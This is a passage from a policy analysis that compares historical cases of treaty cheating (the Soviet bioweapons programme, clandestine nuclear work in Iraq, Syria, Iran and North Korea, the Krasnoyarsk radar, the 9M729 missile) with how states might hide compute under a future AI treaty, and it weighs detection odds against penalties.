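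### Why Soviet leaders went ahead

The documents behind the original decision are still secret, and the scientists who later talked were not senior enough to have seen them. So historians have to infer the leaders' motives from interviews, later documents and what the government did.

Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, claimed that the American programme was continuing. Those briefings don't show that the leaders themselves believed the claim. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known that the Americans had stopped, even if lower-ranking officers did not.

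American intelligence had helped to create this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 a double agent also passed on claims that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons programme. Officials in Washington stopped this in mid-1971. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the 2012 history suggests the deception may have led to a large expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American claims, but they date from at least fifteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence about what leaders believed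 in 1971.

Inspections might have made the suspicion harder to sustain. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories and complained that his tour was superficial, but the treaty gave him no right to a more thorough one. A government that sincerely feared American cheating had no reliable way to check, and officials who wanted a bigger programme could keep using that fear to argue for it.

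Zilinskas infers that the generals wanted new weapons that an enemy would not know about and could not defend against, for use in a war with the United States or China. Leading biologists wanted the programme's money to help Soviet genetics catch up, since it had fallen far behind because the government had supported the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biologist who did most to persuade the leadership, supposedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas warns that the quotation may not be genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov's influence was decisive.

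In hindsight the military benefit looks small. Leitenberg finds that the delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Because the weapons were secret, they also could not deter anyone. CISSM's summary concludes that the programme added nothing to Soviet security. The decision rule, however, depends on the gain that leaders expected in 1971, and the people who described that gain to them wanted the funding.

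The people who chose to cheat may not have been the ones who would have to answer for it. Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the Defence Ministry. Leitenberg describes a small group of scientists, generals and defence-industry officials who kept the programme going, while military officials routinely lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme when he denied it, but Hoffman finds his role unclear before the letter of May 1990. Either way, a threat to punish the Soviet Union might have done little to deter officials whose careers depended on the programme.

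No available record shows what Soviet leaders in 1971 expected to happen if other countries caught them. Zilinskas infers that they thought they could probably keep the secret. They also had little reason to fear the treaty, which had no inspectors and left complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The evidence is much better for 1990, because Hoffman obtained papers in which officials argued about how much to admit. In January the Foreign Ministry proposed telling other governments that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict every earlier claim that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the disputed wording the next day. Admitting the truth would now also expose the earlier lies,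 so the fear of exposure that might once have discouraged cheating gave officials a reason to continue the cover-up.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A biological laboratory is much easier to hide than a large AI cluster. It can look like an ordinary drug factory, without the power supply and cooling equipment that reveal a large cluster. The organisms multiply, so no supplier can ration them as Nvidia or TSMC can ration chips. The Soviet programme also kept seven or eight production plants in reserve, ready to make weapons if war seemed likely. An AI cluster, by contrast, is useful only while it is running and drawing power continuously.

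The convention also had no serious verification measures, and nobody had the right to inspect Soviet sites. An AI treaty with declared chips and challenge inspections would put a cheating state at greater risk of being caught, so a violation would probably not last as long as the Soviet one did.

The Soviet case still offers a rare check on the invented detection rates used earlier. If Pasechnik's defection counts as the discovery, it came about 14½ years into the treaty, which suggests a yearly risk of about 7% and a 19% chance of discovery over a three-year project. If Sverdlovsk counts, the yearly risk is about 25% and the three-year chance is 58%. The great power in the earlier example stops cheating when the chance of discovery reaches 48%, so whether detection deters it depends on whether other governments act on strong suspicion or wait for an insider to confirm it. A single case is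 not enough to estimate either rate precisely, and it provides no evidence about programmes that nobody ever discovered.

The number of people who kept the secret is perhaps the most worrying part of the comparison. At the one-in-a-thousand yearly risk per insider assumed earlier, Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers would almost certainly have exposed it within a year. Even if it averaged only half that many over fifteen years, one exposure in that time implies a yearly risk of about one in 70,000 per person. At that rate, a hidden AI project with 500 insiders would face a yearly risk from leaks of less than 1%, compared with 39% on the earlier assumption.

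That rate depended on Soviet conditions. The state restricted foreign travel, the KGB watched the programme's scientists, and many employees knew only their own part of the work. China could reproduce some of these controls more easily than the United States, but AI researchers in both countries have far more contact with foreigners than Soviet weapons scientists did. Whistleblower protections, which the MIRI draft agreement addresses, might also make insiders more willing to talk.

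A state could hide forbidden AI work much as Biopreparat hid weapons work behind civilian drug factories that outsiders could see. It could run the work in a commercial data center that everyone knows about and leave some of its chips off the declaration. Satellites would find the building without revealing the violation.

A longer project also gives insiders more time to expose it. The Soviet government had to keep its weapons secret for as long as it wanted to have them, which gave Pasechnik time to rise to the head of an institute and then defect. In Plan A, the covert AI project takes 14 years, almost exactly as long as the Soviet programme spent under the treaty before he defected. A project that could finish in three years might be over before any insider came forward.

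## Secret nuclear work in Iraq, Syria, Iran and North Korea: smaller states that paid

Iraq, Syria, Iran and North Korea had much smaller budgets than the Soviet Union, so if expense deters smaller states from secret weapons work, it should have deterred them. All four had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. All four then hid nuclear work from the agency. Iraq and Syria lost their programmes, Iran's is badly damaged but partly unaccounted for, and North Korea has nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the four gave up because the work cost too much.

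### What the programmes cost

None of these governments has published a credible account of its spending. The table shows order-of-magnitude costs that foreign officials and analysts have suggested, alongside rough national incomes at the time.

| Country | What it hid | Rough cost against national income | How others found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment work during the 1980s | Up to $10B over a decade, about 2% of income a year | Inspectors and defectors, after the 1991 war | Inspectors dismantled the programme while UN sanctions continued |
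| Syria | A reactor in the eastern desert | No credible figure | Israeli intelligence, by early 2007 | Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007 |
| Iran | Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Direct cost unknown; over $100B in lost oil sales and investment by 2013, about a fifth of a year's income | An exile group revealed Natanz in 2002; Western leaders announced Fordow in 2009 | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, American and Israeli strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
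| North Korea | Plutonium production, later enrichment | $1–3B over several decades, at most about a tenth of one year's income | Inspectors in 1992, American intelligence by 2002 | A first test in 2006, then a growing arsenal |

These cases give an idea of the total that a smaller state will spend on a secret nuclear program, but they can't be used to measure the added cost of secrecy, because nobody has separated it from the cost of the work itself. Iraq spent close to the $11 billion estimated earlier for a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, even before adjusting for inflation. Its economy was around $50 billion, and it was fighting a war with Iran for most of the program.

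A hidden AI cluster would cost Iran less than 3% of its national income of roughly $400 billion, though it looked prohibitively expensive next to the country's military budget. Iran's losses from sanctions were about nine times the cluster's cost. Its leaders kept enriching uranium as those losses mounted, although they had not chosen the losses in advance, as they would a purchase.

The cluster would strain North Korea's finances much more than the bomb did. The country's national income is around $30 billion, so the cluster's $11 billion cost would be more than a third of a year's output and several times even the highest estimate for its weapons. North Korea could also use its own labour and materials for much of its nuclear work, at prices the state controlled, but it would need foreign currency to buy chips.

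### Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Iraq then put its effort into secret enrichment at undeclared sites, while IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared ones. Baker finds that the inspection system of the time focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons. Inspectors uncovered the programme after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them access to any site they asked to see and defectors told them where to look.

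Governments then strengthened the rules so that inspectors could investigate suspicious sites much more easily. Baker reports no known major failure where the strongest version of these rules applies. That is encouraging for an AI treaty, though an undetected programme wouldn't appear among the known failures.

*Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026), from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, gives Israel most of the credit for stopping Iraq, Syria and Iran. It argues that the outcome depends on whether the country facing a nuclear rival will accept the consequences of a war, as Israel would and South Korea would not.

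Iraq fits this argument badly. The Israeli strike came ten years before the programme ended, and it seems to have pushed Iraq towards a larger and better hidden effort. Inspectors got the access they needed after a much bigger war, fought over Kuwait. Sanctions may also have helped keep the programme from restarting. Jacob (2023), a doctoral thesis on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, concludes that sanctions sometimes played a significant part in ending nuclear programmes, either by limiting a government's resources or by changing its reasons for wanting the weapon. Their effect in Iraq is hard to separate from that of the defeat and the inspections, because all three happened at the same time.

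Of the four countries, Syria offers the best case for using force. Israel found a Syrian reactor before it was running and destroyed it in one night. According to 38 North, Israel feared retaliation, so it kept silent about the raid to let President Bashar al-Assad avoid responding. Syria cleared the site and denied that it had held a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely had. No evidence has emerged that Syria built another reactor, and within four years of the raid the country was in a civil war.

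Israel stopped Syria's secret nuclear project by discovering it while there was still time to respond, and then bombing it. The Syrian government had already spent the money by then, and neither the cost (C in the decision rule) nor any sanction had deterred it.

### Iran

Iran twice failed to keep a nuclear plant secret. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz while it was still under construction. In September 2009 the American, French and British leaders announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about Fordow only days earlier, apparently because it had learned that foreign intelligence agencies already knew.

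Iran has always called its programme peaceful. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, told state media in November 2026 that Iran had built underground to protect its sites from attack, not to conceal them, according to the news agency JNS. After two rounds of bombing, the need for protection is hard to dispute, but it doesn't explain why Iran kept quiet about Fordow for years. A state that built an AI cluster underground could offer the same explanation, and inspectors would find it just as hard to judge from outside.

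American sanctions had little effect on Iran for decades because Iran did not depend on the United States. Broader international sanctions hurt it much more, and in 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. Sanctions changed Iran's behaviour, but the change depended on many countries taking part and on the relief continuing.

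Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. According to 38 North, Israeli officials went into the first campaign expecting far more civilian casualties than Israel suffered. Israel then endured missile and drone attacks and months of economic disruption.

A settlement looked possible in June 2026. The Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a memorandum that would waive sanctions without permanently ending them and require Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. Within a week the two sides disagreed about inspections. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only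 after a final deal.

By the end of November the talks had stalled. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported that Iran had offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours if the United States lifted its naval blockade and sanctions. President Trump told reporters he was not seeking an agreement in any form, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Eslami said the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it had condemned the attacks on them.

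Iran is suffering severe hardship over this position. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in late November that food prices had more than doubled in a year, the currency had fallen to a record low and power cuts were spreading. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Iranians that the government had no money. Much of this hardship comes from the war and the blockade, which are about more than the nuclear programme, so it is an imprecise measure of what Iran would give up to keep enriching uranium. Still, the hardship has not persuaded the government to admit inspectors.

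The strikes did great damage. Grossi has seen no sign that Iran is trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November 2026. But the strikes also made Iran's remaining nuclear material much harder to track. Iran has kept inspectors out of every declared site except the Bushehr power station, and the agency has been unable to track the uranium for about 18 months. Grossi said he could not tell where it was or what had happened to it, the newspaper reported.

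*IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a confidential IAEA report. Iran told the agency on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Nobody from the agency has seen the plant, and its exact location is still unconfirmed. Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran held more than 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but it can't say how much remains.

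38 North acknowledges that Israel may only have delayed an Iranian bomb. A treaty that relies on force should allow for this. A strike can destroy what the attacker knows about but leave inspectors unable to monitor the rest, so the attacker needs intelligence good enough to do without them.

### Why North Korea succeeded

North Korea was very poor, and other governments detected its nuclear programme early. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) traces the programme to the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union and China refused to help North Korea build a weapon. By the end of the 1970s, Kim Il Sung had ordered the construction of a reactor at Yongbyon. American officials concluded around 1989 that he wanted nuclear weapons, and in 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the evidence at its sites. North Korea still carried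 out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

Other governments therefore had about 17 years between a firm American judgement and the first explosion. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park object to calling the case a failure of the NPT, because this overlooks the treaty's role in detecting violations. They have a point, since the inspectors did find the discrepancy in time, but no response to it worked.

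The United States came closest to using force against North Korea in June 1994, when it had a plan to strike Yongbyon. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with the American ambassador and President Clinton to abandon it. Nearly all of South Korea lies within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles, and he expected a war to kill countless people and wreck the economy. According to 38 North, he told an American diplomat 14 years later that a strike would have left everyone better off. His two successors also ruled out military action. A strike now would almost certainly bring nuclear retaliation.

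China opposed North Korea's weapons but weakened the sanctions because it feared that severe ones would bring down the North Korean government and send refugees across the border. According to Miller and Narang, China blocked American efforts at the UN in 1993 and 1994. After the 2006 test, China and Russia weakened the rules for inspecting North Korean cargo.

Export controls had limited effect too, because North Korea had deliberately chosen a reactor that needed few foreign supplies. An American official called its programme the most indigenous in the developing world. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan helped North Korea with enrichment in the late 1990s, but by then the country already had another way to make a weapon.

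A bargain restrained North Korea for longer than any threat did. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations with Washington. The freeze lasted about eight years. During that time, the United States delivered the oil late, fell behind on the reactors and lifted few sanctions, while North Korea began secretly enriching uranium. Miller and Narang blame both sides for the collapse. Miller (2019) recommended prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when a state agrees to a deal, and this history supports that advice.

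In 1998 American intelligence spotted a large underground complex in North Korea that officials feared was a secret nuclear site. North Korea eventually allowed a visit, and inspectors found no evidence of nuclear activity. Soon afterwards, intelligence agencies noticed signs that North Korea was buying parts for an enrichment programme elsewhere. Watching purchases gave them a better lead than searching for large buildings.

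Poverty did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, partly because the government could make its people bear the cost. Miller and Narang note that most theories of proliferation expected such a poor, badly run country to fail. They suggest looking more closely at whether a state can prevent or withstand outside pressure. North Korea traded little with the United States, had a neighbour that would not let it collapse, and could threaten Seoul.

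The decision rule in the first section assumed that discovery cancels the gain. In North Korea it did not, and the government could expect to keep the gain (G) whether or not others caught it. Cheating then pays when

G − C > pL.

The smaller state from the first section that believes its survival is at stake has a gain of $500 billion, a cost of $20 billion and a loss of $100 billion if caught. Even if others are certain to discover the project (p = 1), the gain minus the cost is $480 billion and the expected loss is $100 billion, so the state goes ahead. Better detection alone would therefore not deter it. Other governments would have to threaten losses of more than $480 billion, or be willing and able to stop the project.

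American military action elsewhere may have made the stakes seem higher to North Korea. Its officials cited the wars in Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq as reasons to build nuclear weapons, and Miller and Narang find indications that Kim Jong Il seriously feared an American attack in 2003. Using force against one violator can frighten other states into complying or convince them that they need nuclear weapons to be safe.

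### The states that never started

These four governments went ahead, so we can't learn much from them about how many others considered a nuclear programme and decided against it. If expense had deterred twenty poor states, none of them would appear in the table. The four cases show that cost doesn't deter every smaller state, but they don't show that it deters only a few.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that leaders think about likely sanctions before they start a nuclear programme. In his account, those with the most to lose never start. Sanctions rarely change the minds of leaders who do start, because those leaders have already decided that they can bear the punishment.

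Looking only at cases where sanctions were imposed can understate how well a sanctions policy works. Suppose 40 governments are tempted to build a nuclear weapon. The threat of sanctions deters 30 of them, and actual sanctions then stop one of the ten that go ahead. The sanctions imposed would have a success rate of 10%, although the policy as a whole had prevented 31 of the 40 programmes, or 78%.

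Miller tested the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He measured a state's vulnerability by its economic and security dependence on the United States. In his later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, the measures include trade, aid and American troops stationed in the country. He compared the periods before and after the mid-to-late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. If he is right, dependence should have discouraged new programmes much more after those laws than before.

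He found that after the late 1970s, only inward-looking states with little dependence on the United States pursued nuclear weapons. Sanctions against programmes already under way mostly failed. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) report three successes in 22 cases, or about 14%, in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of the book.

Once imposed, sanctions worked mainly when the government had misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before the American sanctions laws passed, so they had not expected such penalties. Iraq and, for a time, Iran gave way after broad international sanctions, which did more economic damage than American ones alone. This suggests that an AI treaty should set the punishment for a hidden cluster before any state starts building one.

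Miller's evidence is also most open to challenge on the timing of the laws. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, points out that the NPT took effect in 1970, only a few years before Congress acted. Another, Julia Macdonald, adds that the main nuclear exporters began to restrict sales in the mid-1970s. The laws, the treaty and the export restrictions could all have contributed to a fall in new programmes after 1976. The pattern remains when Miller accounts for whether each state had ratified the NPT. But the treaty may have changed the expectations of every government, including those outside it, and the periods overlap so much that statistics can't easily separate its effect from that of the laws.

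Dependence is also an imperfect measure because a country that hosts American troops has more to lose from sanctions but also has American protection, and so less need for a bomb. That protection could explain why dependent states abstained, but it doesn't by itself explain why dependence mattered more after the late 1970s. Miller's main finding therefore still holds, although it is uncertain how much sanctions contributed.

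His study also measures fear of punishment, not the price of a programme. South Korea could have afforded nuclear weapons more easily than the North, but it gave up pursuing them because of what the United States might do. If smaller states are generally like South Korea, deterrence depends much more on their ties to the United States than on their budgets.

All four programmes in the table came to light, so it would also miss any programme that stayed secret and then quietly ended. Baker finds that older inspections missed some undeclared sites, but that other parties discovered the weapons programmes behind those sites, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a bomb. That finding, too, can cover only programmes that somebody eventually learned about.

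### How chips change the comparison

A government that fears for its survival might accept ruinous expense to hide an AI cluster, as North Korea did to build its bomb. But North Korea could make its own plutonium and enrich its own uranium, while nearly every smaller state has to import its AI chips.

In the nuclear cases, isolation helped violators because they had little trade for others to cut off and could continue their programmes with few imports. An isolated state that wants an AI cluster is equally protected from sanctions but has no ready source of chips, so the states of most concern under an AI treaty are different. The United Arab Emirates, which depends on American suppliers for its chips, looks much more like South Korea or Taiwan in the 1970s than like North Korea.

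In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) similarly concludes that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek weapons, because those programmes attract monitoring and make the state more vulnerable to sanctions. A large civilian AI industry could restrain a government in the same way. As with export controls, the restraint is weaker for chips a state already owns.

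The most obvious way around the supply problem is a powerful patron. China protected North Korea from the harshest sanctions but refused to help it build a weapon. A great power willing to supply a smaller ally with chips would give it both hardware and diplomatic cover, so the ally's poverty and isolation would no longer be much of an obstacle. A treaty that treated such a cluster as only the smaller state's violation would punish the ally instead of the great power that supplied it.

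A military strike would probably do more lasting damage to a hidden cluster than it did to Iraq's programme. After the 1981 strike, Iraq could rebuild by other means, largely with its own scientists. A smaller state whose chips are destroyed has to replace them in a market that other governments are now watching closely. A cluster also needs power to be useful, unlike Iran's uranium, which keeps its value in a tunnel with no power supply.

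The output of a cluster, however, is much easier to save. A state can copy a trained AI model and store it elsewhere, so a strike after training may destroy only the means of making the next one. Israel hit Syria's reactor before it had produced anything, and an attack on a cluster would have to come just as early. A three-year project would leave far less time to act than North Korea's, which took 17 years to reach a test after American officials judged that it wanted the bomb.

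38 North lists three things that a country needs for this kind of campaign: public support, allies that keep supplying weapons and diplomatic cover, and intelligence good enough to reveal in time that the other side is close to success. Israel had all three against Iran. It is much less clear that any country would have them against a hidden data center, especially if voters didn't see a large computer as a threat to their lives. No country has bombed a great power's forbidden sites as Israel bombed Syria's, so even a proven willingness to strike smaller states would be weak evidence of the risks the United States and China would face.

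## Great powers caught cheating: the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Syria and Iran, but an attack on a nuclear superpower's forbidden project could start a nuclear war. Any penalty for a great power caught cheating will probably have to take another form. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked on this problem before most arms treaties existed. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960) examined the likelihood that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless the violator also feared that the consequences would outweigh the gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

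### Iklé's question

Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a treaty violation. Restorative measures return the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty. Punitive measures go further, for example through a long arms build-up that leaves the violator worse off than before it cheated. Iklé thought restoration was a weak deterrent because a violator could expect to gain if it escaped detection and to be no worse off if it was caught.

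The decision rule gives the same result. If other governments only restore the balance, discovery cancels the gain but adds no loss, so L is zero and the great power's break-even detection probability is 96%, as calculated earlier.

Punishment works better but burdens the state that imposes it. Iklé wrote of a double sacrifice, in which the injured state must spend more on defence and risk an arms race. He doubted that governments would make this sacrifice, because they might not want to endanger a promising long-term policy over one violation, and public anger would fade quickly. He also expected political and economic sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones.

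Even restoration can be impossible if the injured state doesn't want the forbidden weapon. Roberts points out that the United States would not answer Russian biological weapons by rebuilding an arsenal it had given up in 1969. A government that feared superintelligence would have the same difficulty, as in Gan's model.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Such a defence would have needed very large radars, which took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build, so a new radar in the wrong place would give early warning of a violation. The treaty therefore allowed new radars for detecting missile attacks only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was more than 700 kilometres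 from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that American intelligence discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, probably one or two years after construction began. The taller of its two main buildings eventually reached 270 feet and was impossible to hide, but analysts had little reason to watch that region closely.

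Former Soviet officials say that their government first chose a legal site for the Krasnoyarsk radar at Norilsk, in the far north, but that building on frozen ground there would have been difficult and expensive. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a 1986 CIA report that also concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in the early-warning network and that its location saved money. Some Pentagon officials rejected this explanation and thought the site was better suited to directing missile defences. Koch and colleagues doubt that anyone will establish the real motive.

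If the former officials are right, the Soviet Union broke the treaty because complying cost more. They also say Soviet leaders expected the United States to find the radar soon and dismiss it as a technical violation. On this account, p was close to one in the decision rule and the expected L was close to zero. Better satellites would not have deterred this violation, because Soviet leaders already assumed the existing ones would find the radar.

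Soviet officials first claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, although it pointed towards the horizon. But Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar violated the treaty.

The Soviet government then tried to get something in return for giving up the Krasnoyarsk radar. From 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, according to a November 1987 memo published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. That promise would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. In September 1988 Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international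 centre for peaceful space research.

The United States refused every trade and insisted that only the foundations of the two main buildings could remain, but American diplomats looked for ways to make this easier to accept. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the Soviet Union could dismantle the radar, salvage some of the investment for other uses and join the United States in a statement on the ABM Treaty.

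In September 1989, Gorbachev relented and promised President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament. He said the leadership had needed years to learn the truth, but he had signed the November 1987 memo himself. Demolition was under way by May 1990. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, the United States agreed in principle that Russia could turn what remained into a furniture factory.

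### What changed Moscow's mind

The United States punished the Soviet Union very little. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits in SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in response to Soviet violations generally. But he said the United States would not deploy more long-range missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly. Koch and colleagues found no penalty specifically for the radar and no evidence that senior officials considered economic sanctions.

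In March 1987 Reagan threatened to withhold future agreements, calling compliance with existing treaties an essential condition for new ones. Yet nine months later he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while the radar was still standing. This was much as Iklé had predicted, since the new treaty mattered more to the United States than the old violation did.

The United States hardened its threat in August 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, it said new nuclear arms agreements were impossible until the radar was gone. It also said it might declare a "material breach", which would give it legal grounds to abandon the ABM Treaty. It never declared one, but the Soviet Union had reason to worry because it wanted the treaty to keep restraining American missile defences.

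Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American persistence and the rest to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. The dates suggest that both were necessary. American demands had achieved nothing in the 20 months before Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and he kept the radar for another four and a half years. Roberts puts more weight on the change of government, finding few cases where a violator returned to compliance without one.

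But new leaders were not enough to end every violation. Shevardnadze was still denying the biological weapons programme ten months after he admitted that the radar was illegal. The radar was different, most obviously because anyone with a satellite could see it. The Soviet Union also gave up much less by admitting to the radar, which was a single unfinished installation.

The prospect of future agreements seems to have mattered too. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that Shevardnadze called the radar a blunder because it had endangered the ABM Treaty and made Washington wary of signing others. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) describes the radar's demolition as an attempt to clear the way for a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which the two countries signed in 1991.

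The outcome was what Iklé called restoration. The Soviet Union lost the money it had spent on the radar and some of its credibility, but ended up not much worse off than if it had never cheated. More than six years passed between the radar's discovery and Gorbachev's promise, about twice the length of the three-year AI project considered earlier.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. It continued to bind Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s.

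The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) reports the American account of how Russia disguised the tests. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

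| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | American officials identify suspicious Russian activity |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins telling members of Congress |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently begins deploying the missile |
| December 2017 | The Trump administration announces economic and military measures |
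| October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave the treaty |
| February 2019 | Both countries suspend their participation |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Russia at first denied developing any such missile. After the United States published the missile's designation in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 existed but claimed its maximum range was under 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violating the treaty with armed drones, target missiles used in defence tests, and launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected all three accusations.

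American and Russian officials met in the treaty's compliance commission in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling anything. In December 2017, the Trump administration announced measures against companies that had helped to develop or make the missile, and began research on an American equivalent. It said it would drop both if Russia complied.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania were harmless. American officials replied that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. They demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting infrastructure, but Russia refused.

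### What Russia lost and gained

Russia kept the 9M729 and, according to the American government, had deployed several battalions of it by late 2018. Russia had developed the missile while the United States continued to observe the ban, which gave it a head start of about a decade if the American estimate of when the work began is right. Because the United States withdrew first, Russia could also blame it for ending the treaty.

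The known penalties were modest. Some Russian companies faced economic measures, and Russia's relations with NATO worsened, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the missile because Russia had also seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. The larger penalty was that the treaty no longer restrained the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*, Congress approved $48 million for research on American missiles of the banned type in fiscal year 2019, and the Pentagon then requested nearly $100 million more. Less than three weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres.

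That freedom was less useful in Europe than it might have been. In June 2019 NATO's defence ministers said they had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles there. New missiles with conventional warheads could still threaten Russia, but only if a European government agreed to host them.

Russia may not have regarded the end of the treaty as a loss. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told the American defence secretary that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China with its own missiles. That year Russia tried, with American support, to extend the ban to other countries, but none joined. The Congressional Research Service also describes Russia as interested in threatening missile-defence sites and cities in eastern NATO countries.

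A violator that wants out of a treaty gains when the treaty collapses, so L is negative. Suppose the great power in the invented example would gain $100 billion if the treaty collapsed. With L at −100, its break-even detection probability is 480 / 400, or 120%, so cheating is worthwhile even if others are certain to discover it. Withdrawing openly would release its rival at once, but cheating can keep the rival bound until the rival discovers the violation and decides to leave.

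### When exposure restores compliance

The risk of losing a treaty deters a state that needs its rival to stay bound by it. The Soviet Union feared American missile defences and repeatedly asked the United States to promise to remain in the ABM Treaty, so a violation that might end the treaty endangered Soviet interests. Russia worried more about missiles in countries outside the INF Treaty, and the treaty did not limit those.

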